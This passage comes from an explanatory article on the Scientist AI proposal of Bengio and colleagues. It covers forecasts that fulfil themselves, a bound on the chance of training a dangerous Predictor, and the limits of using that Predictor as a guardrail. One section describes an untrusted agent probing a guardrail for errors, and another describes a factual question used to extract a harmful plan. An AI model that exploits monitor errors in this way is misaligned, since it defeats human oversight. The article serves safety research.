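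The scaffold would then choose which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can audit. For example, it might publish 5% because that forecast has the lower predicted harm. This choice still influences what happens, but people have decided how it should do so.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposes a rule that leaves the system nothing to choose. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, instead of one. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports C, and f(∅) the probability if it reports nothing. The report must satisfy

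$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\}$$

Readers may act on any part, C′, of the report. The equation requires the report to contain exactly the probabilities they could bring about this way. The oracle gives the smallest such set. Heitzig proves that this set always exists, and that it is a single number if publication has no effect.

The bank example is simplest if the answer must also be a continuous range. Suppose depositors react to the highest number in the report, and the bank has a 30% chance of failing without a report. The range must include 30%. Depositors who act on that figure will withdraw their money, raising the chance of failure to 90%, so the range must also include 90%. Acting on any part of the range from 30% to 90% leads to 90% again, so the oracle reports "30% to 90%". If the chance without a report were 10% instead, the same steps would give "5% to 10%".

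As Heitzig intends, the rule removes the oracle's choice but not its influence. It also tends to follow whatever was going to happen anyway. In the first case, publishing the range would start the run.

Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. For the bank it gives "5% to 90%" in both cases, so depositors who look only at the highest number would panic even when the shorter answer would have reassured them. Someone must still choose between the two versions, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. He suggests his rule as a criterion for the scaffold in the Scientist AI, though he notes that his rule produces a set of answers and the scaffold publishes only one.

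### The safety bound

A good training target doesn't guarantee a good Predictor, because training might stop at a bad one by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. At every stage of training,

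$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If we sort all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands of similar loss, R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band.

Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training raises that fraction by a factor of at most 1,000. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in each band after training, so the average over all the bands is also at most one in a million, which completes the proof. If training could raise the fraction by a factor of a billion, the bound would be 1, which would allow every Predictor to be dangerous.

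### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio illustrates the rarity argument with the game of Go. Suppose a player must make 100 good moves to win, and only 1 in 100 of the possible moves is good each time. A player who moves at random has a chance of

$$0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$$

which corresponds to about 664 bits of information. He suggests using this number of bits as a measure of agency. A Predictor that was biased towards a difficult harmful goal would similarly need to get many answers wrong in a coordinated way, so such Predictors should be extremely rare.

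The formal paper gives a larger example, where a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 mistaken safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make all of them would be 10^−20,000.

But one cause can produce many mistakes. A program that plays Go well can win a million games, and by Bengio's count those wins would require 664 million bits, or about 83 megabytes, however short the program is. Similarly, if one Predictor in 1,000 wrongly judged flattery to be harmless, that misconception alone could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is defined as the true fraction. This answers the objection to the theorem,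 but the true fraction is still unknown. The argument is most convincing for harms that would require many unrelated mistakes.

The rarity of dangerous Predictors doesn't by itself show that training will avoid them. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because the loss leads towards them. The argument therefore depends on C_bad being small, meaning that nothing in training leads towards dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that without any signal from consequences, training could lead towards them only through an accidental correlation. They say the same of learned planners with goals of their own, whose harmful errors would still need to be coordinated in a way that training doesn't reward.

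This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards results, but it doesn't show that the danger is negligible. In the theory, the loss covers every question in a vast collection, but real training can sample only some of them, so a network might answer those well and behave differently on others.

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Failing to find any would support the claim, but less conclusively. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't sample them to estimate what fraction of the accurate ones is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate such fractions, and testing whether features that training can detect, such as the size of its adjustments, also predict which networks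 are dangerous.

### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved, relative to the chosen prior |
| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite and training reaches only Predictors possible at the start |
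| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued, but not measured |
| Hidden variables such as "the alloy cracks" keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly | Assumed |

The last assumption could fail because small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by up to 0.01. If 1,000 answers each used the full allowance and the increases added up, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Developers could set a limit for the whole series of answers, but they would have to work out how the risks combine.

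The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that a new material is toxic, the posterior may assign it a low risk of harm, and the theorem gives no protection against that mistake. The theorem also doesn't rule out a posterior that gives weight to hidden agents, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues reply that such agents should appear in the Explainer's explanations, and that accounting for them would raise the estimated risk of harm and make the guardrail more cautious. This works only if the posterior assigns a high enough probability to the agents being dangerous.

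### Informal and contested questions

Most text outside mathematics and science contains no direct observations, so the Predictor would rarely see factual statements about subjects such as politics or friendship. It might give sound answers about alloys but report only what commentators would say when asked whether a politician had lied. Bengio and colleagues expect the hidden variables to prevent this, because they require the Predictor to estimate the probability that each claim it reads is true. They propose checking whether it treats "X is true" and "someone said X" differently, and whether its answers stay the same after translation or paraphrase. These tests could reveal that a Predictor is imitating speakers, but they can't show that its factual answers are right when nobody knows the truth.

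Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. The record "Agent A said that torture is wrong" is definitely true if A said it. The claim that torture is wrong may not have a truth value, and even if it does, they don't guarantee that the system would converge on it. Their method can therefore use moral and political arguments as data without anyone first deciding which are correct.

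The Scientist AI could give a probability that a particular minimum wage increase would reduce employment, once someone had specified what counts as employment. But it could be only as certain as its evidence and prior allowed, as is true of any analyst. The guarantee would not cover whether the increase is good policy unless the user also specified what counts as good.

### Experiments and actions

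The Scientist AI doesn't run experiments or try to resolve its uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages their predictions. In the railway example, either the coating prevents cracks or furnace B makes better metal. An uncoated bracket from furnace B has a 15% chance of cracking under the first theory and a 5% chance under the second, so the system would predict 10%. That answer reflects its uncertainty, but it may be far less useful than coating some brackets from furnace A and seeing whether they crack.

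Under the 2025 proposal, people can use the Predictor's probabilities to design experiments, then carry them out themselves. This keeps the Predictor free of goals, but research would move only as fast as the people or machines running the experiments.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a competitive system may have to search databases, run code and adapt to what it finds. They would put these actions in the scaffold, where people can read the instructions. A program that chose tools could learn from whether a tool improved the Predictor's estimates, but not from whether the tool produced a desired result in the world.

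The scaffold could also turn the whole system into an agent, as a short program can with any good world model, but each action would have to meet a safety condition. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that building such an agent was the programme's next step after the guardrail. He said he had found a way to give the agent the same kind of safety guarantees, but the formal paper explicitly excludes agents built on the Predictor from its scope.

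Bengio responds to the worry that such an agent would be dangerous by saying that people would at least know they were creating one. They could avoid creating one by asking only factual questions and never asking what an agent would do. But a factual question can still be a request for a plan. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. They suggest banning questions about agents' behaviour from any public version of the system and having another copy estimate the harm an answer might cause.

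Using the Predictor as a guardrail on an untrusted agent brings a different risk, because the agent can look for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. If the agent tries 30,000, each with an independent chance of approval, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will pass. Bengio acknowledges that designers would have to prevent agents from exploiting such errors, and the formal paper leaves deliberate attacks of this kind to future work.

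### Cost and experimental evidence

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late because leading AI models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a full-scale version would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches, and that his design can reuse most of the techniques and data behind current models.

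Bengio also argued that his system might be more capable than current models because it would learn to understand the world, not just imitate people. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest more in the idea if that were true. Bengio thought companies didn't yet understand the proposal, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, so the lack of investment is only weak evidence against the design.

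The formal paper contains no experiments, so it can't settle whether the Scientist AI would match other systems. It argues that the rewritten data would still contain everything needed to predict ordinary text. Even so, a system might be harder to train on that data. Fornasiere and colleagues said in March 2026 that LawZero was building the system in stages and testing each component at increasing scales.

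A cheaper test would start with an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the final Predictor this way, but they say that further training such a model on rewritten data, with their objective, could provide evidence about both safety and accuracy. Researchers could train a second copy on the original text for the same time, then repeat a false claim about an alloy many times in both sets of training data, continue training, and see whether each copy changes its answer about whether the metal cracks. If only the copy trained on the original text did, that would be good evidence that recording sources helps a model avoid popular errors. To learn whether the method also prevents a model from acquiring goals, researchers would have to give both copies chances to steer events through their forecasts, as in the bank example, and check whether either favoured particular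 outcomes.
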